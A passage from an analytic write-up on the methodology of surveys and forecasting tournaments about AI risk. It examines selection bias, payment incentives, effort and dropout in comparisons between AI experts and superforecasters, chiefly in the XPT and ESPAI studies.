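| Finished | 14.4% | 5.3% |
| Included in the results | 15.0% | 4.3% |

The ESPAI percentages exclude email addresses that failed, which makes them slightly higher. ESPAI also kept people who answered only some questions, so its results include more people than finished the survey.

ESPAI's response rate was two to three and a half times as high as the other survey's, depending on how it is calculated. This leaves less room for bias but does not show that ESPAI's results are more accurate. O'Donovan and colleagues expect some self-selection, because people who like answering such questions are unlikely to be typical. A survey about AI researchers' responsibilities might attract people who care about AI's present-day effects, just as one about future progress might attract people who think about extinction.

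However, selection alone is a poor explanation for the gap between 38% and 3.4%, because k would have to be about 17 times as high in ESPAI as in the UCL survey. Most of the gap must come from the different questions the two teams asked. Someone can think that AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. That person would count towards the 38% in ESPAI but not towards the 3.4% in the UCL survey.

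Respondents to ESPAI and the UCL survey gave roughly similar answers to roughly similar questions about AI's dangers. In ESPAI, 86% said that false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, a larger share than for any other danger listed. Disinformation was also the most common choice among the UCL respondents, who were given a list of possible harms.

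The 3.4% also depends on how the UCL team sorted the written answers, because it put "alignment and control", with another 4.0% of answers, in a separate category. Karanam, the team's main coder, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the sorting involved subjective judgment and that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story". Adding the categories for advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment would bring the total to at most 12%. Together, these worries would rank slightly ahead of malicious use, but they are varied, and not everyone who raised them had extinction in mind.

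Surveys by teams other than AI Impacts have also found concern about catastrophe. Grace and colleagues describe a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers in which about 20% of those invited took part. The median respondent gave extremely bad outcomes a 2% chance, lower than ESPAI's 5%. In a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Only about 5% of the target population took part in the 2022 survey, so selection could also have had a large effect on its results.

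### Are tournament experts unusually open to strange ideas?

A tournament takes much more time and effort than a 16-minute survey. In a discussion of the XPT, one commenter suggested that joining was a much stranger choice for an expert than for a superforecaster, who already thinks forecasting is worth months of work. The experts who joined might therefore be unusually open to unorthodox ideas. If that openness also makes people more willing to accept arguments for AI catastrophe, the tournament unintentionally selected for worried experts.

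The idea is plausible but untested. Testing it would require giving a personality questionnaire to experts who joined the tournament and to similar experts who declined, then checking whether more open experts gave higher estimates of risk. Without such a test, it is hard to distinguish the effect of openness from simpler explanations, such as the links between the XPT's recruitment channels and effective altruism. Open-minded people may also be quicker to accept good arguments on either side.

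A rough comparison with ESPAI, a short, paid survey with a vague invitation, gives no sign that the XPT's AI experts were more worried than the wider field. If the tournament had attracted unusually worried experts, they should have given higher probabilities than ESPAI's respondents. Instead, the median XPT AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, while the medians for ESPAI's extinction questions were 5% or 10%. The comparison is loose because ESPAI's questions also covered permanent disempowerment, which makes higher answers natural, and because the 95% confidence interval for the XPT median ran from about 0.5% to 10%.

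### Direct evidence on who accepts

None of these surveys measured researchers' beliefs before inviting them, which would be the most direct way to find out whether belief affects who takes part. The evidence is mostly anecdotal. AI Impacts says that people in the AI safety community often know about ESPAI and are enthusiastic about it, and that a handful wrote in to check that their safety-minded colleagues had received an invitation. Grace concludes that such people are probably over-represented, though too few to affect the results much.

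Others refuse to take part because of their opinions. The next round of ESPAI, in 2024, had 1,580 respondents, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. AI Impacts says it contacted tens of thousands of people that year. If that means at least 20,000, the response rate was about 8% or lower, roughly half the 2023 rate.

That year's invitation included a link for people to explain why they were not taking part, but only 12 used it. Two of them gave reasons connected with their opinions, along with other reasons. They expected the research to lead to campaigns to slow down AI, or to attention to long-term risks at the expense of systemic problems, and they disliked that. People who said only that they had no time might also have made time if the subject had worried them more.

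Grace takes this tiny poll to suggest that something like 10% of non-respondents refuse because of their opinions, and doubts that the true figure is even that high. In the 2023 survey, 10% of non-respondents would be 8.5% of the researchers contacted. If they would all have given extremely bad outcomes less than a 5% chance, and opinion played no part in anyone else's decision, counting them would cut the share of researchers giving 5% or more from 58% to 53%. The median would not change. If two in 12 non-respondents refused because of their opinions, as in the poll, the share would fall to almost exactly half.

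Dietterich's refusal, the two opinionated people who declined and the enthusiasm of safety researchers all suggest that people worried about AI risk are more likely to take part than sceptics. This evidence comes from a small number of people, so it supports the direction of the difference better than any estimate of its size.

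## Are the groups paid the same, and do they have the same reasons to try?

Pay can affect an accuracy gap by changing who joins a study or how hard participants work, and the XPT's payments could have done both.

### What the XPT offered

The call for experts listed pay of $2,000 to $10,000, depending on a participant's engagement and accuracy, with details to follow after selection. The minimum commitment was three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks, or 36 to 48 hours in total. At the lowest payment, someone who worked the minimum hours for 16 weeks would have earned about $42 an hour, while someone who worked ten hours a week over the same period would have earned $12.50 an hour.

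The organisers also offered ten prizes of $2,000 to people who completed the application survey. More accurate answers to some of the survey's forecasting questions raised an applicant's chance of winning. With about 500 applicants, the prizes averaged $40 per application. They were worth more to people who expected to forecast well, so they may have attracted experts who already liked forecasting.

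Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that FRI had also set aside grant money to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030 for accurate short-run forecasts. The 2030 bonus was a weak reason to work in 2022 because it was eight years away. To someone who discounts future money at 5% a year, $1,000 in 2030 was worth about $680 in 2022, and at 10% a year, about $470.

It is unclear whether experts and superforecasters were offered the same terms. The call was aimed at experts and gave no terms for superforecasters. Karger described the bonuses without distinguishing between the groups, which suggests both could earn them, but he did not say whether both groups received the same basic payment.

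The bonuses used a proper scoring rule, meaning one that gives forecasters their best expected result when they state what they really believe. The Brier score has this property. If a forecaster believes an event has probability p and states q, her expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Nothing she states can change the first term, and the second is zero only if she is honest.

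The same formula shows how little a forecaster can earn by improving a forecast. Suppose an event's true probability is 20%, and a day of research would move her forecast from 10% to 20%. Her expected Brier score would improve by 0.1², or 0.01. If a study paid $100 per question minus $100 times the Brier score, the research would earn her an extra $1 on average. The XPT may have used a steeper formula, but any smooth reward of this kind pays little for small improvements.

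FRI did not pay participants for the accuracy of their own forecasts on the longest-run questions because, Karger said, it was hard to make anyone care about $10 for being right about 2100. Instead, FRI asked for each participant's own forecast without a reward, then rewarded participants for predicting what superforecasters and experts would say. Its report focuses on the unrewarded forecasts, including those for human extinction from AI.

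### How the same fee can be a weaker incentive

Suppose a graduate student could earn $30 an hour elsewhere and an industry researcher could earn $150. Both consider a 48-hour tournament:

| | Student | Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings given up | $1,440 | $7,200 |
| Net gain if the tournament pays $2,000 | $560 | −$5,200 |
| Net gain if the tournament pays $10,000 | $8,560 | $2,800 |

Economists call the earnings given up an opportunity cost. At the lowest payment, the student gains money by taking part, but the researcher loses $5,200, so she will join only if other reasons, such as curiosity or worry about AI, are worth at least that much to her. A flat fee may therefore attract ordinary graduate students but only unusually motivated senior researchers.

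Hourly earnings are an imperfect measure of what forecasters give up to take part. A salaried professor who forecasts in the evening loses no pay but gives up leisure or research time. A retired superforecaster may give up no earnings.

Opportunity cost also affects how hard people work after joining. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, model a forecaster who chooses how much effort, e, to spend gathering information. The error in her information has variance 1/e, so doubling her effort halves her expected squared error. She cares about the truth with strength α, and a prize adds an incentive of strength π. In their model the prize depends on other people's forecasts. If it instead rewards closeness to the truth, and each unit of effort costs c, she will try to minimise

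(α + π)/e + c·e

which she does by choosing e = √((α + π)/c).

The researcher's time costs five times as much as the student's. If the two care equally about the truth and the prize, the researcher will put in about 45% (1/√5) as much effort as the student, and her expected squared error will be 2.2 times as large. She would match the student's effort only if her combined incentive were five times as strong. Real scores would differ by less, because study can't remove all the uncertainty about a future benchmark result.

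Surveys provide some evidence that people with more valuable time are harder to recruit. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports on a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, found that respondents had lower h-indexes (a measure of productivity and citations) than non-respondents and were more likely to work in academia. ESPAI's respondents differed from its non-respondents in the same ways. Opportunity cost would explain this if industry pays more and successful researchers have more demands on their time, but famous researchers may also respond less often because they get too much email.

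The median respondent took 17.4 minutes to complete the 2019 survey, which would cost the $150-an-hour researcher about $44. A 48-hour tournament would cost her about 165 times as much, so the same filter could be much stronger there.

### Reputation and other reasons to try

The XPT's call for experts also appealed to people's wish to have an impact, their curiosity and their interest in learning a useful skill. It quoted Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, as saying that taking part was "a very high-impact activity". His endorsement would mean much more to many people in that movement than to a machine-learning researcher who had never heard of him, so experts with ties to effective altruism may have had an extra reason to join and work hard.

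One participant later said the tournament had felt like a drag at times. They kept going because they felt committed, believed the world needs more forecasting, and wanted the money.

Superforecasters also have a reputation to protect, since they are known for accurate forecasts and poor scores threaten that. An AI researcher is better known for her papers, and perhaps for her public positions on AI. She is unlikely to lose her job over a careless forecast, but if she has spent years warning about a catastrophe, she may find it awkward to give it a 1% chance.

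FRI keeps participants' institutions and roles confidential, which should weaken both motives because outsiders would struggle to connect a forecast with a person. The reputation of superforecasters as a group is less protected, because FRI publishes the group's results.

Reputation probably matters differently on questions about 2100. Nobody will score those forecasts for decades, so superforecasters have less to fear from being wrong, while experts still have a reason to stay consistent with their public statements. In the XPT, strong proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. FRI's researchers suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm their views as embarrassing feedback became less likely. But the same pattern would appear if these participants sincerely believed the danger would come later.

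### Does higher pay bring in more experts?

Grace and colleagues tested the effect of payment before sending most of the invitations for the 2023 ESPAI survey. They assigned 5% of the email addresses, about 1,000 people, to a group offered $50 or an equivalent charitable donation for completing the survey, and another 5% to a group offered nothing. The paid group's response rate was substantially higher, so they decided to pay everyone, including those in the unpaid group.

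A trial of this size can detect a moderate effect. If payment made no difference and 15% of both groups responded, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about three percentage points. But the team sent the trial invitations on 11 October and the rest on 15 October, so it compared the groups for at most four days. Some of the difference may have come from people who would have responded anyway, but did so sooner because of the money.

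Grace has also said that she once tried offering $100, which seemed to lower the response rate, if it had any effect. She did not say how many people got the offer or whom she compared them with. The trial was probably not a careful experiment, because AI Impacts still lists in its FAQ paying some people much more than $50, and estimating the effect, as something it could do to study nonresponse bias.

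A small trial could easily show an effect in the wrong direction. If 200 people were offered each amount, and the $100 offer really raised the response rate from 15% to 18%, the trial would still show a lower response rate for that offer about one time in five. The negative effect could also be real, since an email from a stranger offering $100 for 15 minutes' work looks a bit like a scam.

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which covers other results from the 2019 survey, reports that one in ten respondents won a $250 gift card. Taking part was therefore worth $25 on average. By the team's count, 17% of the 3,030 people contacted completed at least part of the survey. ESPAI paid twice as much in 2023 for a survey of similar length and had a response rate of 15%. The two teams wrote to different lists of people in different years, so the comparison is weak evidence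 about the effect of pay alone. Together with the ESPAI trials, though, it suggests that going from nothing to $50 matters more than going from $50 to $100.

According to the invitation, people in some countries could only direct the $50 to charity, which may have made the same offer less appealing there.

Paying people to join may help a survey of opinion but harm a comparison of accuracy. A survey benefits if $50 brings in researchers who have no interest in the subject. In a forecasting tournament, the same researchers might do just enough work to collect the fee. If many experts joined for the money while most superforecasters joined for fun, the experts could score worse even if they were no less able.

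### Does paying for accuracy improve forecasts?

Karger, Monrad and their co-authors tested this in an experiment on the survey platform Prolific in June 2021. They recruited 1,479 members of the public and excluded 195 for failing comprehension or attention checks, finishing in under 15 minutes, or giving logically impossible forecasts. The remaining 1,284 answered ten questions that would all resolve on 30 June, on topics such as COVID-19, the weather, the stock market and oil prices.

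Everyone got $5, and the researchers offered five $100 prizes in each of three randomly assigned groups. They told the control group that nobody would score their forecasts and that a random draw would decide the winners. In the second group, the prizes went to the people whose forecasts were closest to the outcomes. In the third, the prizes went to the people whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters, a method called reciprocal scoring.

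| What decided the prizes | People | Median error | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 433 | −0.34 | 37 |
| Closeness to outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | 41 |
| Closeness to superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | 44 |

Errors are measured in standard deviations from the control group's average, and lower is better. The control group's own median is below zero because a few very large errors pull its average up. Tying the prizes to outcomes lowered the median error by 0.19 standard deviations, and tying them to superforecasters' answers lowered it by 0.18. Both improvements were statistically significant, but the difference between the two rewarded groups was not. On a second measure, which also scored how well people expressed their uncertainty, the medians were −0.32 for the control group, −0.61 for the group rewarded for matching outcomes and −0.51 for the group rewarded for matching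 superforecasters. The difference between the two rewarded groups was statistically significant on this measure.

Because the researchers assigned the rewards at random among people they had already recruited, the rewards could change how hard people worked but not who joined. The average prize money was about the same in each group, roughly $1.20 per person, so the experiment shows the effect of tying pay to accuracy but not whether a larger fee would help. Some of the improvement may have come from people knowing they would be scored, since the rewarded groups got both the scoring and a chance at the money.

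The effect is about as large as the 0.18 standard deviations between the XPT's most and least accurate groups, though the two figures describe different populations. Incentives could therefore matter in a comparison as close as the XPT's. But the experiment compared rewarding accuracy with not rewarding it, and the incentives of the XPT's experts and superforecasters probably differed much less, since Karger's account suggests that both groups could earn accuracy bonuses.

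It is also unclear whether reciprocal scoring would work as well on AI risk. The method encourages people to report their own best guess if they expect the panel to reach the same conclusion. An AI expert who thinks superforecasters badly underestimate the danger has to give a low probability to score well, even if her own estimate is high. Her answer would then show what she expects superforecasters to predict, which is useful to know but a poor substitute for her own estimate of the risk.

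Karger and colleagues also gave the survey to 17 superforecasters, whose median error of −0.87 was 0.34 standard deviations better than that of the public group offered prizes for matching outcomes. But each superforecaster received $25 instead of $5, and the researchers told them that the five best scores would win prizes. If they were competing only among themselves, each had about a 29% chance of winning, compared with about 1% for a member of the public. The superforecasters spent a median of 135 minutes on the survey, more than three times as long as the public group. Their lead therefore reflects higher pay, probably better odds of a prize, and much more time, as well as any advantage in skill.

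## How much time and effort does each group give, and does more effort improve accuracy?

The XPT had 59 main questions. Many of them asked about several dates, which is probably why FRI counts 172 in total. Someone who worked the minimum three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks and tried to answer everything would have had 37 to 49 minutes for each main question, including time spent reading background material, writing a rationale and arguing with other people.

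FRI required all participants to forecast the core risks, such as human extinction from AI, and assigned each of them a random subset of the other questions. McCluskey, one of the superforecasters, recalled that the organisers asked people to focus on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraged them to look at more. Someone who spent the minimum hours on only 15 questions would have averaged 2.4 to 3.2 hours on each. Random assignment stops people from answering only the questions they find easy, but participants could still choose among the questions FRI hadn't assigned them.

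Participants in the XPT first forecast alone, then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The two groups argued with each other only after that. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which draws on the XPT's forecasts of biological catastrophe, reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. This is consistent with the requested minimum of 36 to 48 hours, but the figure combines both groups.

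### Which group did more in the XPT?

The number of people who answered each question gives a rough comparison of the groups' effort. Of the 89 superforecasters, 88 answered the question about human extinction from AI, as did 71 of the 80 experts of all kinds. The optional question about computing power drew answers from 33 superforecasters and 7 experts, only two of them AI experts, so superforecasters were about four times as likely as experts to answer it.

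McCluskey took figures like these as a sign that superforecasters were more persistent, and noted that they generally supplied more than 55% of the answers to a question. But superforecasters made up 53% of the participants, so a share just above 55% would mean the two groups answered at almost the same rate. The question about computing power is much stronger evidence, though it may be an extreme case. Some of the experts who didn't answer had left the tournament altogether, which is different from working less.

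Several participants have described their effort fading. One said that by the time superforecasters and experts started talking to each other, everyone had been working on the tournament for months, and the organisers no longer required people to post on the forum. Another did less than they wanted because the tournament took so much work and their motivation kept falling. McCluskey thought discussion became much less productive after a couple of weeks, yet the persuasion stages lasted nearly three months.

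Others complained about their teammates. One participant said only about a third of their group joined the discussion. Another remembered people giving an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, even though anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050. Researchers can use such errors to detect carelessness years before the questions resolve.

These are the memories of a few people who chose to comment online, and most did not say whether the careless forecasters were experts or superforecasters. Their comments make it likely that effort declined during the tournament but don't show which group's effort declined more.

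### How can researchers measure effort?

The obvious measure of effort is hours, which Atanasov and Himmelstein describe estimating by multiplying the number of times a person logged in by the median session length. This misses work done away from the forecasting website. It would leave out the time an AI researcher spends reading papers about benchmarks at work, but count the time a superforecaster spends reading the same papers with the site open.

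Researchers also measure effort by counting how often people revise their forecasts. One standard measure uses the logarithm of the number of forecasts per question, so that going from one forecast to two counts as much as going from ten to twenty. It excludes repeats of the same number, which researchers track separately. Neither measure counts the effort of someone who checks the news every week but enters nothing because she sees no reason to change her mind.

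Accuracy also depends on when people last update their forecasts. In a 2018 geopolitical tournament, forecasts became steadily more accurate as the resolution date approached. Someone who updates the day before a question resolves will tend to beat an equally skilled forecaster who last updated three months earlier. This mattered less in the XPT, where everyone stopped updating on 31 October 2022, when most of the answers were still years away.

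Researchers can also count the words in people's written rationales as a measure of effort, but people write for different reasons, so the length of a rationale may not reflect how much thought went into it. Atanasov and Himmelstein left the language of rationales out of their analysis because forecasters who worked alone, with no reward for explaining themselves, had written too few rationales.

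People may skip questions because they have run out of energy. Skipping can also be a sign of skill, since a good forecaster may recognise that a question has no correct answer. The XPT website may have added to the confusion. McCluskey found it too complex, and said forecasts were often invisible to others because the forecasters had done something in the wrong order.

All of these measures vary widely from person to person. Participants in the 2018 tournament forecast an average of 14 of its 188 questions, with a standard deviation of 26. Since nobody can answer fewer than zero questions, a spread that wide means that most people answered only a few and a small number answered many. A group's average can therefore be a poor guide to how much its typical member did.

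Language models make effort harder to measure. The XPT ended a month before ChatGPT came out, but a participant in a later study could use a model to find the latest benchmark results. She could then finish an hour's research in minutes and log less time without being less careful. A model could also write her rationale, which would make the rationale weaker evidence of her effort.

Copying a model's forecast is riskier. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports the results of contests between professional forecasters and a team of the best AI bots on Metaculus, a forecasting website. The professionals scored higher in all four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, and the difference was statistically significant in three of them. They still led individual bots on the site's 2026 leaderboard. In those four quarters, a superforecaster who submitted a bot's answer unchanged would probably have been less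 accurate as a result, while a hurried expert might have been more accurate. If one group relied on models more than the other, the accuracy gap between the groups would partly reflect how each used them.

### Do people who work more forecast better?

In geopolitical tournaments, forecasters who put in more effort are more accurate on average. In Atanasov and Himmelstein's rough ranking of five types of skill measure, behaviour on the platform comes third, behind past accuracy and closeness to other people's forecasts but ahead of tests of intelligence and personality. Behaviour here includes effort, but also how extreme a person's forecasts are and whether they are logically consistent.

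Atanasov and Himmelstein stress that these relationships are correlational, so they don't show that anyone would improve by working more. Skilled forecasters may simply enjoy forecasting and spend more time on it. To see how misleading this could be, measure accuracy, effort and skill in standard deviations and suppose that

accuracy = b × effort + c × skill + luck

If ρ is the correlation between skill and effort, the correlation between effort and accuracy will be b + cρ. Suppose that one standard deviation of extra effort improves accuracy by 0.1 standard deviations (b = 0.1) and the same amount of extra skill improves it by 0.5 (c = 0.5). A researcher would then find:

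| Correlation between skill and effort (ρ) | Correlation between effort and accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 |

The true benefit of extra effort is the same in every row, but in the last row it accounts for only a quarter of the correlation. If weaker forecasters work longer to keep up, ρ is negative and the correlation understates the benefit instead.

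More updating isn't always better. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe a test for excessive updating. If a forecaster starts at probability p and all of her updates are justified, nobody can predict which way she will move next. Her squared changes, including the final jump to 0 or 1 when the question resolves, should then add up on average to p(1 − p), the expected Brier score of her first forecast. For someone who starts at 50%, that total is 0.25. A person who moves between 40% and 70% five times reaches 5 × 0.3² = 0.45 before the question resolves. One such case could be chance, but most forecasters in the Good Judgment Project consistently moved too much by this standard. Some of their updates were probably reactions to news that should not have changed their minds.

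### What does randomised evidence add?

Random assignment removes the problem of skilled people choosing to work more. According to *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the XPT's call for experts, the tournament would include a training module, CHAMPS KNOW, that had improved accuracy in a randomised trial. Giving everyone the same training makes a comparison fairer, but the training may still have helped the experts more, because some superforecasters had presumably learned similar lessons in earlier tournaments.

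The trial supports the claim that training helps, but it doesn't show how much an extra hour of work improves accuracy. The Prolific experiment on incentives provides a little more evidence on this. People rewarded for matching outcomes spent four minutes longer than the control group, and those rewarded for matching superforecasters spent seven minutes longer, yet the median error fell by almost the same amount in both groups. The extra three minutes brought no visible gain, so the first four probably don't explain the whole improvement. The prizes may also have made people concentrate harder.

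The effect of practice is harder to assess. Superforecasters have answered many questions and learned how accurate they were. In the 2018 tournament, questions stayed open for an average of 68 days, so people could learn from their mistakes within months. The XPT recruited experts with a promise of valuable practice, but participants could not check most of their answers until long after the tournament had ended. Research on the Good Judgment Project found that the same people tend to do well over time, but practice could still matter a lot, because everyone might improve while their ranking stayed the same.

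Some studies give their groups different amounts of time. *ForecastBench* (2024), which compares language models with people, asked members of the public to answer 20 questions in a one-hour survey, or about three minutes per question. It gave 39 superforecasters nine days to answer 20 questions, and about halfway through let them see and discuss one another's forecasts. The superforecasters' results therefore reflect extra time and teamwork as well as skill.

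*ForecastBench* scored each group's median forecast, which gave the public one advantage: its medians drew on an average of 49 responses per question, compared with eight for the superforecasters. Larger crowds tend to be more accurate because individual errors cancel out. In the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual. Low effort can therefore make a group's median less reliable if many members skip a question, even if those who answer are as accurate as usual.

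### An attempt to settle the disagreement over AI risk

In April and May 2023, FRI tested whether more work would bring experts and superforecasters closer together on extinction, as it should if they disagreed because one side hadn't read enough. The test was an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people with opposing views work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the organisers recruited 22 people because they disagreed. Eleven were experts concerned about the risk, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts.

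For eight weeks, participants read background material, made forecasts, and talked online and by video. They also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered soon and whose answers would change people's minds about the long-run risk. The median time spent was 80 hours for the sceptics and 31 hours for the risk-concerned experts, and individual totals ranged from 25 to 100 hours. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that people spent "maybe 50 to 100 hours" on the project, which fits the sceptics better than the risk-concerned experts.

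The sceptics also spent more time on each question and were more likely to meet deadlines. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the sceptics may have been more conscientious. They may also have had fewer demands on their time. The sceptics, who were mostly superforecasters, did far more work than a group of experts in the same project, which is consistent with superforecasters also having been the more persistent group in the XPT.

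The sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe (human extinction or a permanent collapse) by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the risk-concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The arguments in the project explain only part of that fall. Six people in the risk-concerned group lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so partly because policymakers and the public had begun to notice AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

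Each group could summarise the other's arguments well. If the sceptics had given low probabilities because they didn't know the case for concern, 80 hours of work should have moved them further. Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against low engagement as the cause of the disagreement. That seems about right, because the organisers didn't randomly assign people to work for 10 hours or 100, and they picked people with strong opposing views, who may be unusually hard to persuade. Karger said he had seen no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement, though nobody has tried it.

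The XPT had a similar result, although FRI had not chosen the participants for their opposing views. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

Much of the disagreement in the collaboration was about timing. The median risk-concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The groups gave fairly similar probabilities to a broad set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, 40% for the risk-concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Another month of reading would not necessarily change that assumption or that distrust.

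The collaboration provides little evidence on whether effort improves forecasts of AI progress over a year or two. It measured whether people moved towards each other, but two groups can fail to converge whether or not one of them becomes more accurate. Most of its short-run questions also will not have answers until 2030.

Effort may help more on those questions because a forecast of next year's benchmark score depends partly on facts that anyone can look up, such as the current record and how fast it has been rising. A forecaster who hasn't checked them may be badly wrong in a way that an hour of research would fix. Forecasters can't look up how long it will take AI to displace humanity in the same way.

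The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between XPT participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved near-term questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100. A difference in effort between the groups could therefore change which one looks better at predicting benchmarks while barely changing their disagreement about extinction.

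## Who drops out, and whom do the remaining forecasts represent?

About half of the XPT's experts left before it ended, compared with a fifth of its superforecasters. One reader of FRI's report on the tournament put the dropout rates at 51% and 19%, and the 2025 journal version seems to support both figures. According to *Deep Analysis*, a comparison of the two versions that was written by a language model and is labelled unverified, a footnote in the journal version says that 111 people completed all four stages, 72 superforecasters and 39 experts. That would mean 17 of the 89 superforecasters (19%) and 41 of the 80 experts (51%) did not finish. Together they made up 34% of the participants, which matches the overall dropout rate that the 2023 report gives for the period from initial forecasts to the end.

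Superforecasters made up 53% of the people who started and 65% of those who finished, so an average over all finishers gives their views more weight than an average over all starters would. Chance would almost never produce a difference in dropout rates this large between groups of this size.

Experts who left in the last week and those who left after the first round both count as dropouts. The 51% also covers experts in every field. If the 32 AI specialists left at the same rate as the others, about 16 of them finished, but the totals alone are consistent with any number from 0 to 32.

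In Rodriguez and Harris's interview, Karger said the experts didn't have time to engage with every part of the tournament in as much detail as FRI would have liked. A commenter on the report suspected experts were especially likely to have second thoughts about joining. Second thoughts are more likely than a lack of time to be linked to an expert's views.

### Karger's defence of the final forecasts

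Karger thinks dropout was a big problem for measuring how much people changed their minds. Because so many experts left, FRI may have underestimated how much people would have updated if everyone had stayed.

He is "not too worried" about the groups' overall forecasts. The people who stayed changed their minds very little, and he thinks those who left would not have changed much either. He therefore considers the final forecasts "very representative" of what FRI would have collected without dropout.

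Even if he is right that nobody would have changed their mind, this conclusion does not follow when only the people who stayed gave final forecasts. Suppose the 39 experts who finished had all said 2% throughout, and the 41 who left had all said 10% and would have kept saying it. The median among the finishers would be 2%, but the median for all 80 would be 10%. The finishers represent the whole group only if the people who left had made similar first forecasts.

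FRI could avoid this problem by counting the last forecast of each person who dropped out in the final results, and it seems to have done so at least some of the time. According to the footnote quoted in *Deep Analysis*, the article reports data from people who dropped out "in relevant analyses". FRI's report also lists 88 superforecasters and 71 experts of all kinds for the question on human extinction from AI, but only 72 superforecasters and 39 experts finished, so at least 16 of the listed superforecasters and 32 of the listed experts must have dropped out.

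If the final medians include all these people, Karger's position is much stronger. The leavers' views are still in the data, and the medians are wrong only to the extent that the leavers would have changed their minds later. His guess that they wouldn't have is plausible, since the Forecasting Research Institute found that few of even the most active participants changed their minds. But people who leave a debate early may differ from those who stay.

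Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the first forecasts of participants who dropped out with those of participants who finished. The Unjournal, a project that commissions public evaluations of research, asked in 2024 whether the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had adequately considered bias from dropout. *Deep Analysis* found no formal analysis of the issue in the journal article, and less discussion of it than in the 2023 report. The comparison would need only each participant's first forecast and a list of who finished. FRI's *xpt-lib* contains the code for the report's analysis, so anyone with the individual forecasts could build on it.

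Finding no significant difference between the forecasts of experts who left and those who stayed would be only limited reassurance, because the groups are small. Suppose that experts' forecasts of extinction vary so much that one standard deviation is a factor of ten. With 16 AI experts who left and 16 who stayed, the difference would be statistically significant only if one group's typical forecast were about five times the other's. With all 41 leavers and 39 stayers, the threshold would be a little under three times.

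FRI has since tried to avoid the problem. For a study of nuclear risk, Karger said, it was surveying 100 experts instead of bringing them together for four months, and might send them another survey later.

### How a median can fall when nobody changes their mind

In the XPT's first, private round, the median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 6% among AI experts and 0.5% among superforecasters. By the end, the medians were 3% and 0.38%.

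The difference between the groups therefore fell from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6. The ratio of the experts' median to the superforecasters' fell proportionally less, from 12 to about 8, and Karger says that someone who cares about ratios would not see much convergence here. He also puts little weight on the result's statistical significance (p < 0.05), because the calculation treats the forecasts as independent and a lot else was going on. The superforecasters' arguments may have persuaded the experts, or news that people were paying more attention to AI safety may have reassured them.

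A change in who was forecasting could also have lowered the experts' median. Consider nine invented experts, four of whom leave:

| | Probability of extinction (%) | Median |
|---|---|---|
| All nine, first forecasts | 1, 1, 2, 3, 6, 10, 15, 20, 30 | 6% |
| The five who stay, first forecasts | 1, 2, 3, 6, 10 | 3% |
| The five who stay, final forecasts | 1, 2, 3, 6, 10 | 3% |

The median halves although no one has changed their mind, because three of the four people who left had given high forecasts. To measure persuasion, researchers should compare the first and final forecasts of the people who stayed, which here show no change.

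Keeping the leavers' old forecasts prevents this error but can hide real changes of opinion. Suppose instead that the experts at 6%, 15%, 20% and 30% leave, and the other five halve their forecasts. With the leavers' old forecasts included, the median falls from 6% to 5%, but it would have fallen to 3% if all nine had stayed and halved their forecasts. Karger was worried about underestimating changes of opinion in this way.

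If FRI kept the leavers' forecasts in its final medians, their departure can't explain much of the fall from 6% to 3%, and some AI experts must have lowered their estimates. Few of them may have changed their minds, though, because the median of 27 answers is the 14th-highest, and a handful of people moving from just above 6% to 3% could shift it substantially. The 95% confidence interval for the experts' final median, about 0.5% to 10%, also includes their initial median of 6%.

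If the final medians instead covered only finishers, the direction of the bias would depend on who left. Karger suggested that some experts would rather work on reducing these risks than spend 50 hours forecasting them, so those who joined may have been less concerned than those who stayed away. If experts also left during the tournament for this reason, their departure would have lowered the median, which did fall.

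Three superforecasters told Karger that they didn't want to join because they thought the risks were small and the experts were wrong. If similar people had dropped out during the tournament, the superforecasters' median would have risen, but it fell slightly. Refusals by worried experts and sceptical superforecasters would also have made the XPT's groups look more alike than experts and superforecasters in general. Karger was less concerned about this for the experts, because their forecasts were close to those in earlier studies of expert opinion.

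### How much could the missing scores matter?

Dropout is harder to deal with in an accuracy comparison when the people who left never answered the questions being scored. In the XPT, many people who dropped out had already made a first forecast, which researchers can score. In a panel such as LEAP, which runs for three years, someone who leaves has no forecast for any question asked later.

Researchers can still work out the best and worst averages the full group could have had. If a share r of a group stays and the stayers' average Brier score is s, then

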